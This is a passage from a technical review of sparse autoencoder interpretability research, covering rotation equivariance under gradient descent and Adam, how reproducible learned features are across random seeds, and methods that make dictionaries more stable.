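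The codes have no such freedom. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show what a rotation of the codes does in a linear autoencoder, which has no nonlinearity and no sparsity penalty. Its decoder D has k perpendicular columns of length one, its codes are z = Dᵀh, and its reconstruction is DDᵀh. Replacing D with DR, where R is a k × k orthogonal matrix, gives

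(DR)(DR)ᵀ = DRRᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

so the reconstruction is unchanged, while the codes become Rᵀz. A linear probe, which detects a concept from a weighted sum of all the codes, works as well as before if its weights rotate too.

Rotating the codes changes how many of them carry the concept. Randomly mixing one active code with 63 inactive ones gives each a typical size of 1/8 and raises the L1 penalty from 1 to about 6.4, a much larger increase than the earlier 45-degree rotation of two codes caused. In an SAE with ReLU, the reconstruction also fails, because about half of the rotated values are negative and ReLU can't output negative codes. Unit-length decoder columns rule out rescaling the codes, so only reordering them leaves an SAE's loss unchanged.

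This distinction matters when judging an SAE by its reconstruction. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M for five rounds on text it had generated and adapted the original SAE to the model after each round. They compared the results with those for a copy trained for as long on real text. Adapting the SAE largely closed the gap in reconstruction. Probes that used all the codes also recovered, but probes that used only the best one, two or five did not. Partial mixing of the codes would produce this pattern, but the algebra shows only that such mixing is possible. Results on the larger Gemma-2-2B varied from layer to layer.

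### From the loss to a training run

An equivariant loss doesn't by itself guarantee that training finds the rotated dictionary, since the loss may have many minima. It helps to keep apart three statements about rotation:

- **The loss is equivariant.** Rotating the activations and the SAE together leaves the loss unchanged.
- **A single run is equivariant.** Rotating the activations and the starting weights together, with the same batches in the same order, produces the rotated version of the same trained SAE.
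- **The distribution of outcomes is equivariant.** Over many random starts, rotated activations yield rotated versions of the dictionaries that the original activations yield, with the same probabilities.

For gradient descent, equivariance of the loss implies equivariance of a single run. Let θ stand for all the SAE's weights and let T be the operation that rotates them as described above. Since T turns each encoder direction, each decoder direction and the decoder bias by Q and leaves the encoder bias alone, T is itself a rotation in the space of all weights. Call the loss on the original activations L and the loss on the rotated ones L′, so that L′(Tθ) = L(θ). By the chain rule, the gradient of L′ at Tθ is T∇L(θ). One step of gradient descent with step size η then gives

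Tθ − ηT∇L(θ) = T(θ − η∇L(θ))

which is the rotated version of the original run's next step. The two runs therefore stay exactly one rotation apart, step after step, until training ends. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give this proof for stochastic gradient descent on any loss, and note that it also covers momentum. Renormalizing the decoder columns after each step causes no trouble, since it changes only their lengths.

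For the distribution to be equivariant, the random start must also have no preferred direction. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, list the requirements for ordinary fully connected networks: gradient descent with or without momentum, no regularization other than L2, and independent Gaussian starting weights in the first layer. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states the condition on the starting weights more generally, requiring that rotation leave their distribution unchanged. For a classifier, this condition applies only to the first layer, because the labels don't rotate with the inputs. An SAE must output the rotated activation, so its decoder must also start without a preferred direction.

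### Why a simple rotation test measures the seed

One way to test equivariance is to rotate the activations, train a second SAE with the same SAE seed and settings, undo the rotation and match features. This doesn't return the original dictionary, even under gradient descent, because the test rotates the activations but not the starting weights θ₀.

The starting point θ₀ equals T(Tᵀθ₀), so it is the rotated version of Tᵀθ₀. Single-run equivariance therefore implies that training from θ₀ on the rotated activations gives the rotated version of the SAE that training from Tᵀθ₀ on the original activations would give. Undoing the rotation after training leaves an SAE for the original activations that started from Tᵀθ₀ instead of θ₀. In the two-dimensional example, a feature that starts at (1, 0) on the rotated data behaves like one that starts at (0, −1) on the original data.

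If the random initialization has no preferred direction, Tᵀθ₀ is exactly as probable as θ₀. The simple test therefore compares two SAE seeds, and the rotation only supplies the second one. In five models with very uneven activations, Delisle and Tan found that 47 to 63% of features matched between seeds at a cosine similarity of 0.7. A researcher who ran the simple test on those models with gradient descent could expect a similar overlap and might blame the rotation for the features that didn't match.

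The new start isn't fully independent of the old one, because the angles among the starting directions stay the same. But their orientation relative to the data changes, and in high dimensions a random rotation makes each starting direction nearly perpendicular to its old one. A one-degree rotation, however, moves each starting direction by at most one degree, so the two runs may end in the same dictionary.

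Some common initializations have preferred directions. In the protein-model SAEs of *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, the decoder columns start as Gaussian vectors scaled to length one, which have no preferred direction. But the encoder uses PyTorch's default, which draws each weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d. Each row of encoder weights is then a random point in a cube, and a dense rotation tilts the cube, so the distribution changes. The difference is small in practice, because each rotated weight is a sum of many small independent terms and is therefore close to Gaussian, with the same variance as before. A signed permutation maps the cube onto itself, so rotations of that kind are still exactly equivalent to a new seed.

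### Adam's dependence on the coordinates

Researchers train most SAEs with Adam, and for Adam the single-run argument fails. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average s of its square, and moves the weight by

η·m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. At the first step, after Adam's correction for starting both averages at zero, the fraction is g/(|g| + ε). This is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size.

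Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 1). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 1), which is 39 degrees away from the gradient. If rotating the data turns the gradient onto the first axis, the gradient becomes (10.05, 0) and the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is along the gradient. Rotating that step back gives (0.995, 0.0995) instead of (1, 1), so two runs that started from equivalent weights are no longer equivalent after one step.

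A signed permutation avoids this problem because the step rotates with the gradient. The 90-degree turn used earlier changes the gradient from (10, 1) to (−1, 10) and the step from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which is the old step turned by 90 degrees. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that signed permutations are the only rotations with this property. The first step shows why. With η set to 1 and ε ignored, a gradient along a single axis gives a step of length 1. If a rotation spreads that gradient over n coordinates, the new step has a 1 or −1 in each of them, so its length is √n. Rotating the old step would keep its length at 1, so the two steps can match only if n is 1. The rotation must therefore map every axis onto a single axis, which makes it a signed permutation.

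An RMSNorm transformer permits these same rotations while its gains are in place. Training an SAE with Adam on a relabeled copy of such a model, from a relabeled start and on the same batches, therefore gives the relabeled SAE, up to rounding. Adam adds error only when the rotation is dense.

There is reason to expect a dense rotation of a residual stream to affect training. The gradient for one row of the encoder is the activation h multiplied by a number, so a coordinate with outlying activations produces large gradients in every row. Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by its typical size, which has roughly the same effect as standardizing each coordinate. A dense rotation spreads the outliers evenly across coordinates, so this division has much less effect. When Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 in randomly rotated weight coordinates, Adam's averages of squared gradients similarly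 became more alike across weights.

Experiments outside SAEs show that the effect of rotation can range from slight to drastic. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) comes closest to testing rotated activations, because it rotated the training data of a small ReLU network. The network had to separate two clusters of points with one label from a single cluster with the other, which is best done with a bent boundary. On the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary and gradient descent learned a straight one. After a rotation of only 5.6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, and a worse one than gradient descent's. The paper's proof covers a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of the current gradient, but its experiments confirm the effect for Adam itself. The task came from earlier work that had used it to show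 Adam's advantage, so it is a demanding case rather than a typical one. Still, the result shows that a small rotation can lead Adam to a different kind of solution, not just to slightly different numbers.

Rotating the weight space of large models mostly slows training. With one random rotation across all weights, Maes and colleagues found that Adam trained GPT-2 16% more slowly and a small vision transformer 96% more slowly. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports clearly worse training for a rotated GPT-2. But Maes and colleagues found that the effect depended on which weights they mixed. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm, while mixing the weights that leave the same neuron did some. Rotating an SAE's activations mixes the weights that lead into each feature in the encoder and the weights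 that leave each feature in the decoder. If their finding carries over to SAEs, Adam's dependence on coordinates should show most in the decoder.

Singh measured how much rotation changes the solution that training reaches. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix from random measurements by learning it as a product of two factors. Singh rotated the hidden coordinates that the factors share, which leaves their product unchanged, and trained again. Signed permutations and dense rotations moved the starting weights by almost the same amount. Adam arrived at the same matrix to about 15 decimal places after a signed permutation, but after a dense rotation the matrix differed by 33% of its size on average. Gradient descent reached the same matrix in both cases.

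The solutions in Singh's experiment were different but not worse on average, because only the random start distinguished one set of hidden coordinates from another, and the start had no preferred direction. SAE activations, however, have special coordinates, so a dense rotation could change how good the typical dictionary is, as well as which dictionary a run finds.

The dependence on coordinates is easy to remove. All the weights of one direction can share a denominator based on the average of their squared gradients, which a rotation doesn't change because it preserves the length of the gradient vector. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) introduces a rotation-equivariant version of Adam for geometry tasks, and Singh applies this kind of pooling to the rows of a matrix. In an SAE, each encoder row, each decoder column and the decoder bias would have its own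 denominator. The optimizer Muon, which sets all the singular values of each update matrix to one, is also equivariant. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses Muon to train related models and reports convergence up to five times faster than with Adam. Muon works on matrices, so the decoder bias would need a separate equivariant rule.

### A controlled experiment

There appears to be no published comparison of SAEs trained on rotated activations with SAEs trained on the originals. Sweeney rotates an SAE after training, DePavia and colleagues train classifiers on rotated data, and Erdogan and Lucic study rotated input images. For SAEs, the result for gradient descent is therefore supported only by the algebra, and the size of Adam's effect is unknown.

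Singh proposes a protocol for testing any claim of equivariance during training, and it adapts easily to SAEs. One trains a reference SAE and then several others on the same batches in the same order, changing one thing each time:

| Activations | Starting weights | Expected with gradient descent | Expected with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same | Identical | Identical |
| Original | Same, plus noise of about 10⁻⁷ | Rounding baseline | Rounding baseline |
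| Signed permutation | Permuted to match | Near rounding baseline | Near rounding baseline |
| Dense rotation | Rotated to match | Near rounding baseline | Unknown gap |
| Dense rotation | Not rotated | Like a new seed | Unknown |
| Original | New SAE seed | Seed baseline | Seed baseline |

The Adam runs could use a standard recipe such as Delisle and Tan's, which trains a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 and four times as many features as coordinates for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. The gradient descent runs may need many more steps to reach a comparable loss. The two optimizers should be compared at similar loss so that an undertrained dictionary isn't mistaken for a stable one.

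To score a run, one undoes the rotation and compares decoder directions. If the initial weights were rotated with the data, each feature should keep its index, so one can compare features by index and avoid the false matches that a nearest-neighbor search can produce. If the initial weights weren't rotated, or the run used the new seed, the features have to be paired first. To keep the figures comparable, one would also compute the paired score for the runs with rotated initial weights.

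The experiment includes a run with added noise because rounding errors grow during training. TopK could make this worse, because when two codes nearly tie for the last active place, a tiny error decides which feature fires and learns from that token. In Singh's tests on small transformers, two copies trained with Muon from rotated starts drifted far apart, which looked like a failure of equivariance. But two copies that differed only by noise of 10⁻⁷ drifted apart by the same amount. With Adam, by contrast, the rotated copies differed about 10,000 times as much as the noisy ones after one step.

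Judging the size of Adam's gap requires the seed baseline. In Singh's transformers, the gap was real but much smaller than the gap between seeds. Singh aligned the two rotated copies as well as possible and averaged their weights. On a text task, this raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the usual unit for language models), while averaging two models with unrelated initializations raised it by 1.72. If SAEs behave similarly, Adam would recover most of the rotated dictionary when the initialization is rotated too. If their gap came close to the seed baseline, the features an SAE learns would depend on the model's arbitrary coordinates about as much as on the random seed.

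## Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the SAE seed. When they trained two SAEs with about 131,000 features each on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other.

### How many features two seeds share

Most of Paulo and Belrose's detailed results come from a smaller model, Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the output of the model's sixth MLP, using 32,768 features, TopK, Adam and 8 billion tokens. They initialized each feature's decoder direction to equal its encoder direction. After training, they paired the features of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. Under their strict rule, a feature counted as shared only if it had the same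 partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this rule.

A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives a figure of 53%. This figure also comes from Pythia-160M, with a dictionary a quarter the size of Llama's, so it doesn't contradict the 30%. It is harder to reconcile with the 42%, because the model, layer, dictionary size, amount of text and matching rule all appear to be the same. Neither publication explains the difference. The ICLR 2026 paper is the more careful source, but the gap suggests that any single figure is uncertain by around ten percentage points.

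Seven more seeds brought the total to nine SAEs. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would remain unmatched. So some features reappear far more reliably than others. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, suggested that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed, which is the share left unmatched when only two SAEs are compared. The ICLR version omits this.

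Paulo and Belrose repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model. SAEs trained on smaller models tended to share more features than those trained on Llama. Within Pythia-160M, the overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. MLP outputs gave more overlap than the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

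Many of the unshared features still have a clear meaning. In one test, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activates it, then used only that explanation to pick out new activating passages. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Shared features scored higher on average, but one unshared feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation feature.

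### Why no rotation aligns the two dictionaries

Both SAEs receive the same activation vector h for each token, so a rotation Q that maps the first SAE's inputs onto the second's must satisfy Qh = h for every token. If the activations span the whole space, only the identity satisfies this. No rotation is therefore needed, and the 30% and 42% already measure the overlap between aligned SAEs.

One could instead fit a rotation directly to the two sets of decoder directions, ignoring the activations, but any rotation large enough to align the unshared features would generally misalign some of the shared ones. Pythia-160M has about 13,800 shared features in a 768-dimensional space, and they already line up without any rotation. If they span the space, the identity is the only rotation that leaves all of them in place.

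A small example shows how two dictionaries can fit the same data without being rotations of each other. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of (1, 0) or (2, 1):

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45) |
| Codes for (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Codes for (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 and 2.24 |
| Angle between the directions | 90° | 27° |

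Dictionaries A and B both reconstruct every activation exactly. No rotation can turn A into B, because rotations preserve the angles between features and those angles differ in A and B. Feature matching gives one shared feature, with a cosine of 1, and one unshared pair, with a cosine of 0.45.

The example also suggests why an L1 penalty might make SAEs more repeatable. The codes for (2, 1) sum to 3 in dictionary A and 2.24 in B, so the penalty is lower for B. In a TopK SAE that allows two active features, neither dictionary has an advantage. Ties like this could become more common as k grows, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k lowers the overlap. Their own explanation is that the SAE loss has many local minima. In the ICLR version, they add that TopK's abrupt switching of features on and off may make the problem worse.

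*Aligned Training* attributes part of the variation between seeds to "rotational degrees of freedom". In a standard SAE, each feature's encoder direction can turn away from its decoder direction during training. This differs from a rotation of the activation space because each feature can turn by a different amount. Fixing the dot product of the two directions at 1 improves repeatability for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. This constraint is rotation-equivariant, since rotating both directions together preserves their dot product.

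### Objections to the count

A threshold of 0.7 might reject pairs that represent the same concept. EleutherAI also tried a looser rule with no cosine threshold, which required only that a feature have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, over 30% still failed.

The choice of rule can matter much more than that. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They varied the amount of data instead of studying seeds alone, but they used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, including BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch at once:

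| SAE type | Activations | Same partner in both matchings | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The looser rule, however, accepts many pairs whose features have different meanings. In one pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responds to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same feature number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. A shared start would make it easier for both matchings to find the same partner.

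Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations of matched features were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the drop is large. These results would support a threshold of 0.6 about as well as 0.7, but a threshold of 0.4 would include many false matches.

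One-to-one matching isn't the cause of the low overlap either. When Paulo and Belrose used best match instead, the percentage barely changed.

Dead features, which never fire, are another possible cause of the mismatch. They receive little or no training signal from the reconstruction, so they could keep their random starting directions and lower the overlap for reasons unrelated to the model. The rarest features in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs tended to lack counterparts, but many unshared features fired more often than shared ones. In SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most frequent. Only 127 of the dictionary's 16,384 features were in the rarest group, so they can't account for most of the mismatch there.

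Song and colleagues dispute the ranking of SAE types. On the residual stream of Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven types. TopK's matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and about 83% of the pairs were above 0.58. But for each type they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, and they used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose. They also attribute the 30% overlap to standard ReLU SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs.

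Results from the vision model DINOv2 agree with Paulo and Belrose's. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an average matched cosine of 0.71 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 0.54 for TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (84% against 90%), so the comparison isn't entirely even. No type of SAE seems to be the most repeatable in every setting, and careful tuning can make TopK SAEs much more repeatable than the 30% figure suggests.

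### Whether different dictionaries support the same conclusions

Two SAEs could learn different features and still be equally useful. Ghosh and colleagues found some evidence for this using SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. Even SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's next-token predictions nearly as well as the reference SAE. They were also about as accurate at detecting a given concept from a single feature, although only 2% of the features in the BatchTopK SAE passed the strict matching rule. Scores for removing knowledge or changing one attribute of an answer varied more, and extra data didn't consistently improve them.

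Such scores describe a dictionary as a whole, so they don't show that a finding about a particular feature will hold in another SAE. Li tests this by removing a feature in one SAE and its matched partner in the other, then comparing the effects on the network's output. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. A researcher can apply some findings from one dictionary to another, but has to test each pair.

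Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make a stronger claim in *PHYSSAE*. They trained SAEs on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations such as those for heat flow or moving waves. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs for each network. They conclude that the features change with the SAE seed, but removing a feature linked to a physical quantity still has a localized effect on the solution.

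The evidence that features are unstable across seeds is strong. The average matched cosine for each equation was between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1 to 2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. With 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, a typical best match would have a cosine of about 0.27, so the SAEs matched each other barely better than chance. Almost no features were dead, so dead features can't explain the low cosines.

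The claim of stable effects has much weaker support. Patil and colleagues measured the smallest share of the domain that contains 80% of an ablation's effect. That share averaged 32% for SAE features and 59% for principal components. But according to their published procedure, they used only the first of each network's three SAEs for these measurements, so the result can show stability across model seeds but not across SAE seeds.

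Patil and colleagues report a standard deviation across model seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results list values from 0.11 to 0.33. Those values also include differences between physical quantities, so both statements could be true, but the listed values don't support the smaller figure. For four equations, removing the feature linked to a physical quantity affected a larger part of the domain than removing control features of similar activity, yet they count this as a success. They haven't established whether localization survives a change of SAE seed, but they could test this by repeating the ablations with their other two SAEs.

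### A penalty on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook tried to reduce the variation by adding an L2 penalty on the weights. They also made two common choices, initializing the decoder as the transpose of the encoder (tied initialization) and keeping decoder columns at length one. The fixed column length makes the decoder's total squared length constant, so the penalty effectively acts only on the encoder.

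They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70m, using three seeds. With regularization, the share of features remaining in use that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The average best cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The success rate of steering rose from 6.3% to 13.0% of trials, though this counts only features for which a language model could write a valid explanation. All 300 sampled features from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the regularized SAE.

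The penalty improved repeatability but left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in use at k = 40. About 35% of these were shared, or roughly 600 features, compared with at most about 330 in the ordinary SAE. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features to check. The ordinary SAE's repeatability was also unusually low, far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M with the same kind of initialization.

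The method preserves rotation equivariance. The L2 penalty and the unit-length columns depend only on lengths, so a rotation doesn't affect them. Weights that are tied at initialization also remain tied after a rotation. Rotating the activations by Q turns the encoder W into WQᵀ and the decoder D into QD, and if D = Wᵀ, then QD = QWᵀ = (WQᵀ)ᵀ.

### A dictionary built from the data

Fel and colleagues restrict where the decoder directions can go. They first use K-means, a clustering algorithm, to summarize the activations by 32,000 cluster centers. Each feature's decoder direction must then be close to a weighted average of these centers:

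dᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼcⱼ + λᵢ

The cⱼ are the centers, which stay fixed during training. The weights mᵢⱼ are zero or positive and sum to one for each feature, and λᵢ is a small correction of limited length. Fel and colleagues call the method an Archetypal SAE without the correction and a relaxed Archetypal SAE with it.

On DINOv2, the average matched cosine across four runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for TopK. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3% and 89.5%. Older matrix factorization methods were about as repeatable as the relaxed version but explained only 55 to 67% of the variance.

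Some of this repeatability may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, feature i starts exactly at center i. If several runs use the same centers in the same order, their decoders start out identical. A fairer test would recompute the centers from a different random start for each run, or shuffle them before training.

Fel and colleagues also evaluated the features without comparing runs. They made collages of known objects and checked whether individual features could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed version averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Its features were also closer to the directions that image classifiers use to recognize classes. The restriction therefore seems to improve the features as well as make them more repeatable.

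The archetypal construction also preserves equivariance. K-means depends only on distances, so clustering rotated activations from a rotated start gives the rotated centers Qcⱼ. Multiplying the formula by Q then gives

Qdᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼQcⱼ + Qλᵢ

Rotating the data leaves the weights mᵢⱼ and the length of the correction unchanged. It also rotates the decoder's starting directions, because the decoder starts at the centers. A rotation test would only need to rotate the encoder's starting weights by hand.

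The construction also removes part of Adam's dependence on coordinates. The gradient for mᵢⱼ is the dot product of cⱼ with the gradient for dᵢ. Both vectors rotate together, so their dot product is unchanged, and Adam makes the same update to mᵢⱼ in any coordinates. The encoder and the correction λᵢ still depend on the coordinates. The published recipe also standardizes the data "element-wise". If this means that each coordinate has its own scale, it would break the symmetry for dense rotations before training begins. *PHYSSAE* has the same problem, because it standardizes every hidden unit separately.

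### Whether to require repeatability

Song and colleagues argue that consistency across runs should be a standard test of SAEs, reported alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If features change with every run, other researchers can't easily replicate a finding about them, and the work of interpreting them has to start again. Steering and removing unwanted knowledge also depend on well-defined features. Consistency matters even more when the training data is private, because outsiders can't check a feature against it.

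They also use a theorem from sparse coding to argue that high consistency is achievable in principle. Suppose two dictionaries each reconstruct the data exactly with at most k active features per activation. If the data is varied enough and both dictionaries meet the "spark condition", the dictionaries must contain the same directions, up to order and scale. A dictionary meets this condition if no two different codes with at most k active features give the same reconstruction.

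The theorem's condition fails whenever 2k exceeds the number of dimensions d and the dictionary has at least 2k features, because any 2k directions are then linearly dependent. The SAEs of Patil and colleagues used at least 77 active features on average in 128 dimensions, so the theorem can't apply to them. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only for a specially constructed dataset of k·C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. Even Song and colleagues' toy problem, with 16 features and k = 3, would need 940,800 such examples. They used 50,000, and TopK still recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. The theorem shows that unique dictionaries are possible, but doesn't predict how repeatable a real SAE will be.

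Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations, and don't expect it to recover a complete and unique list of the model's features. Another toy experiment by Song and colleagues supports part of this view. When the SAEs had twice as many features as there were true ones, they matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. A feature that doesn't reappear in a second run can therefore still be real. Song and colleagues accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but want evidence of stability before researchers make causal or safety claims.

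Some claims about features need more repeatability than others. If a researcher claims that adding a certain direction makes a model refuse requests, an experiment on the model can test this whether or not another SAE finds the same direction. Repeatability matters much more for claims about a complete set of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. Since one SAE can miss a clear feature that another finds, failing to find a deception feature in a single dictionary would be poor evidence that the model has none. Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds wouldn't settle the question either, because SAEs trained by the same method could all miss the same feature.

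## Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2: which features return

Comparing two SAEs shows what share of their features they have in common, but not which features would reappear in further runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations, from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, and changed only the SAE seed. Each SAE has 16,384 features, up to 64 of which can be active on a token, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text.

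### How often a feature returns

Gerasimov and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and look for each of its features in the other 95, using best match by decoder cosine and the usual threshold of 0.7. Their estimate of the feature's reappearance probability is

p̂ = (number of runs with a match) / 95

A feature with matches in 38 of the other 95 runs has a p̂ of 0.40. The standard error of p̂ is at most about 0.05. A feature is stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which requires matches in at least 91 runs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, which means matches in no more than four.

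The mean is about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the matching rule is looser. Many features return in almost every run, a smaller group returns in almost none, and relatively few fall in between. At k = 64, 52% of the features are stable and 10% are unstable. A separate comparison of models and layers in the same paper lists 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setting, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

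With dictionaries of the same size, the unstable share also varies between networks, from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

A match here means only that two decoder directions are close, and the evidence on whether matched features also behave alike is mixed. In SAEs on Pythia-70m, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that stable features and their matches fire on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. Li used a stricter test, which compares the effects of removing each feature of a pair. In vision models, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the layer and the SAE. Li's pairs include some with low cosines, though, so the share among close matches should be higher.

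### Sparsity rules compared

The way an SAE enforces sparsity strongly affects how many features return. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer with the same dictionary size. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
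| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The table shows that, at equal sparsity, ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features but explain less of the variance than TopK SAEs. A ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains about as much variance as a TopK SAE with 32, so its stability comes with nearly three times as many active features. JumpReLU has a better trade-off, matching the best TopK SAE's explained variance with a third as many unstable features and only slightly more active features (93 instead of 80).

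### What the unstable features do

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%) and tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of a language model's explanations of unstable features and 11% of its explanations of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable features respond to words starting with "Tor" or "Div", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to "so as to" and similar phrases. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

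To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues masked randomly chosen features by setting their codes to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in firing rates. By the average rates above, this removes about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group, which should make the unstable features look more important than they are. Even so, masking them barely lowered the explained variance, while masking far fewer stable features lowered it a lot. GPT-2's next-token loss showed the same pattern when the masked reconstruction replaced the real activation. The result also held after they rescaled each reconstruction to its original length, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain it.

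Delisle and Tan found a seemingly opposite result. They removed features one at a time from SAEs on GPT-2 and ranked them by how much each removal worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

The cause is a single direction that holds 97% of the variance in the GPT-2 activations. Suppose an activation has only this component, (1, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) reconstructs it exactly. So do two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with codes of 0.83 each, because their sideways parts cancel. Many other pairs of angles work equally well under TopK, as long as it has room for a second active feature, so each seed can settle on a different set. Removing one of the two features leaves (0.5, −0.67), which has a large sideways error. This is why these features look so important.

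An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because the penalty is 1 for the single feature and 1.67 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK, the share of the top 50 that had a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

The two results are compatible because masking random features measures the typical member of a group, while the ranking picks out extremes. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability. The activations probably differed as well. An SAE that rebuilds a direction holding 97% of the variance should explain at least 97% of the total, but the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explained about 89%, so their data or preprocessing seems to have avoided the dominant direction. Where that direction is present, removing a given unstable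 feature may still do harm, even if such features have little impact on average.

### A control on an untrained network

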